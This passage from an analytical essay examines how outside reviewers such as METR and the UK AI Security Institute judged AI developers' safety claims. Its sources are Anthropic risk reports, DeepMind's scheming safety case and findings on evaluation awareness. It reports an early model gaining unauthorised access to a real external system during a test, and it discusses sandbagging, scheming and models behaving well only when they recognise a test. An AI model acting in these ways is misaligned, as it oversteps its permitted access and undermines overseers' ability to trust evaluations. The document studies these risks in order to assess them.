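The wording may also have influenced the answers. The form stated that the survey was a main input in deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

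METR also found gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. Ruling out full automation also doesn't rule out danger, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests supported this conclusion and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A claim can be well supported even if its maker's argument for it is poor, but a certifier who has only that argument should call the claim undetermined.

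### When silence is good evidence

When months of public use produce no reports of a capability, that counts as a null result only if somebody was in effect looking for it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a model can't automate a field of research. Suppose also that if it could, there would be an 80% chance of a credible report by now. The lack of reports then raises their confidence to about 98%. If the chance were only 10%, their confidence would rise to about 91%.

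If a released AI model could fully automate an ordinary field, it seems fairly likely that someone would report it, because thousands of companies have a financial reason to try and a success would be hard to hide for long. A lack of reports is therefore some evidence that the model cannot do this. The evidence is weaker soon after release, because people need time to build tools around a new model. It is weaker still for secret misuse, since someone making a weapon would not announce it. It also comes too late to help with the decision to release the model, because the public has to use it first.

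METR had relied on similar evidence earlier in the year. In a review of Anthropic's claims about sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Nobody knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had already gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

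*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August. The company's earlier search of about 141,000 test records had found three similar incidents but missed a set of records. A lack of public reports couldn't have shown whether the fourth incident had occurred, because it happened in a private test.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search. It scanned about 481 million records automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding them again is a useful but limited check that the method can detect such cases, because Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan. The automated scan would also have missed any incident that left no sign of internet access in the records.

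Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, then lowered its rating of its past safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. A lack of classifier alarms during those months would have been weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

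### What outsiders can't see

Public reports are also a poor guide to what is happening inside an AI company, which may have stronger models than the public has and far more computing power to run them. METR saw much more in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic shared extensive internal data on training, test scores and its researchers' work.

METR published its findings in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them as showing that the abilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR had criticised Anthropic in the spring for leaving out this possibility, when the staff survey asked only about replacing a researcher.

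On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at the models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had by then crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. These judgements don't conflict, because an early warning should come before the danger. A threshold can therefore be undetermined, or even crossed, while the overall risk is still low.

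METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is plausible enough that the redactions aren't strong evidence that it was hiding bad news. METR had also seen the redacted material, and was free to share its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

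But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra had argued in September that outside scientists should not have to rely on such trust, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She considers companies' current safety claims too vague to verify or disprove.

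An outside review can also depend heavily on the company being reviewed. METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it (METR, 2026).

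### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need to act as stealthily as the most skilled people and have situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

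The structure is sensible, because if severe harm requires both abilities, showing that either one is missing would be enough to rule it out. Six outside reviewers spent about four months of combined working time on the case and published their assessment in April 2026. They applied the Assurance 2.0 framework and used the idea behind the likelihood ratio to judge how strongly the tests supported each claim.

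| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the situational awareness that DeepMind tested for | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The claims about real use have less support because they cover much more than the tests did. In real use, the model might have tools, memory or accumulated information that it lacked in the tests. Some of the stealth tests also overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. DeepMind also had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests. The reviewers declined to quantify the support because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

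They also questioned whether severe harm requires much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software change caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. But they show that one harmful change can get past ordinary checks, and a model that needed to deceive people only once might not need to be very skilled at deception. If severe harm doesn't require much stealth, a model that fails a stealth test could still be dangerous.

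The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, although it was unclear whether the company had done so. As research, the case deserves credit for being unusually explicit, which made such detailed criticism possible. The reviewers also noticed that it could soon become invalid. Developers are trying to give their models many of the abilities that stealth and situational awareness depend on, because they also make a product more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate the case.

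### When a model recognises the test

Situational awareness also affects tests of how a model behaves. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts, so its good behaviour is unreliable evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The testers therefore had very few cases in which the model gave no sign of suspicion, which are the cases that would tell them most about ordinary use. The result doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected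 an evaluation.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognise them all as tests. Records of real use help more, if somebody examines them well enough to notice misbehaviour. It is also hard to tell, as Cotra points out, whether a model that does well on an alignment benchmark has simply learned in training to do well on that benchmark.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that the company conceded objections in the report without changing its conclusions.

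In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Their agreement therefore depends on a claim of inability and will need new evidence as the models improve.
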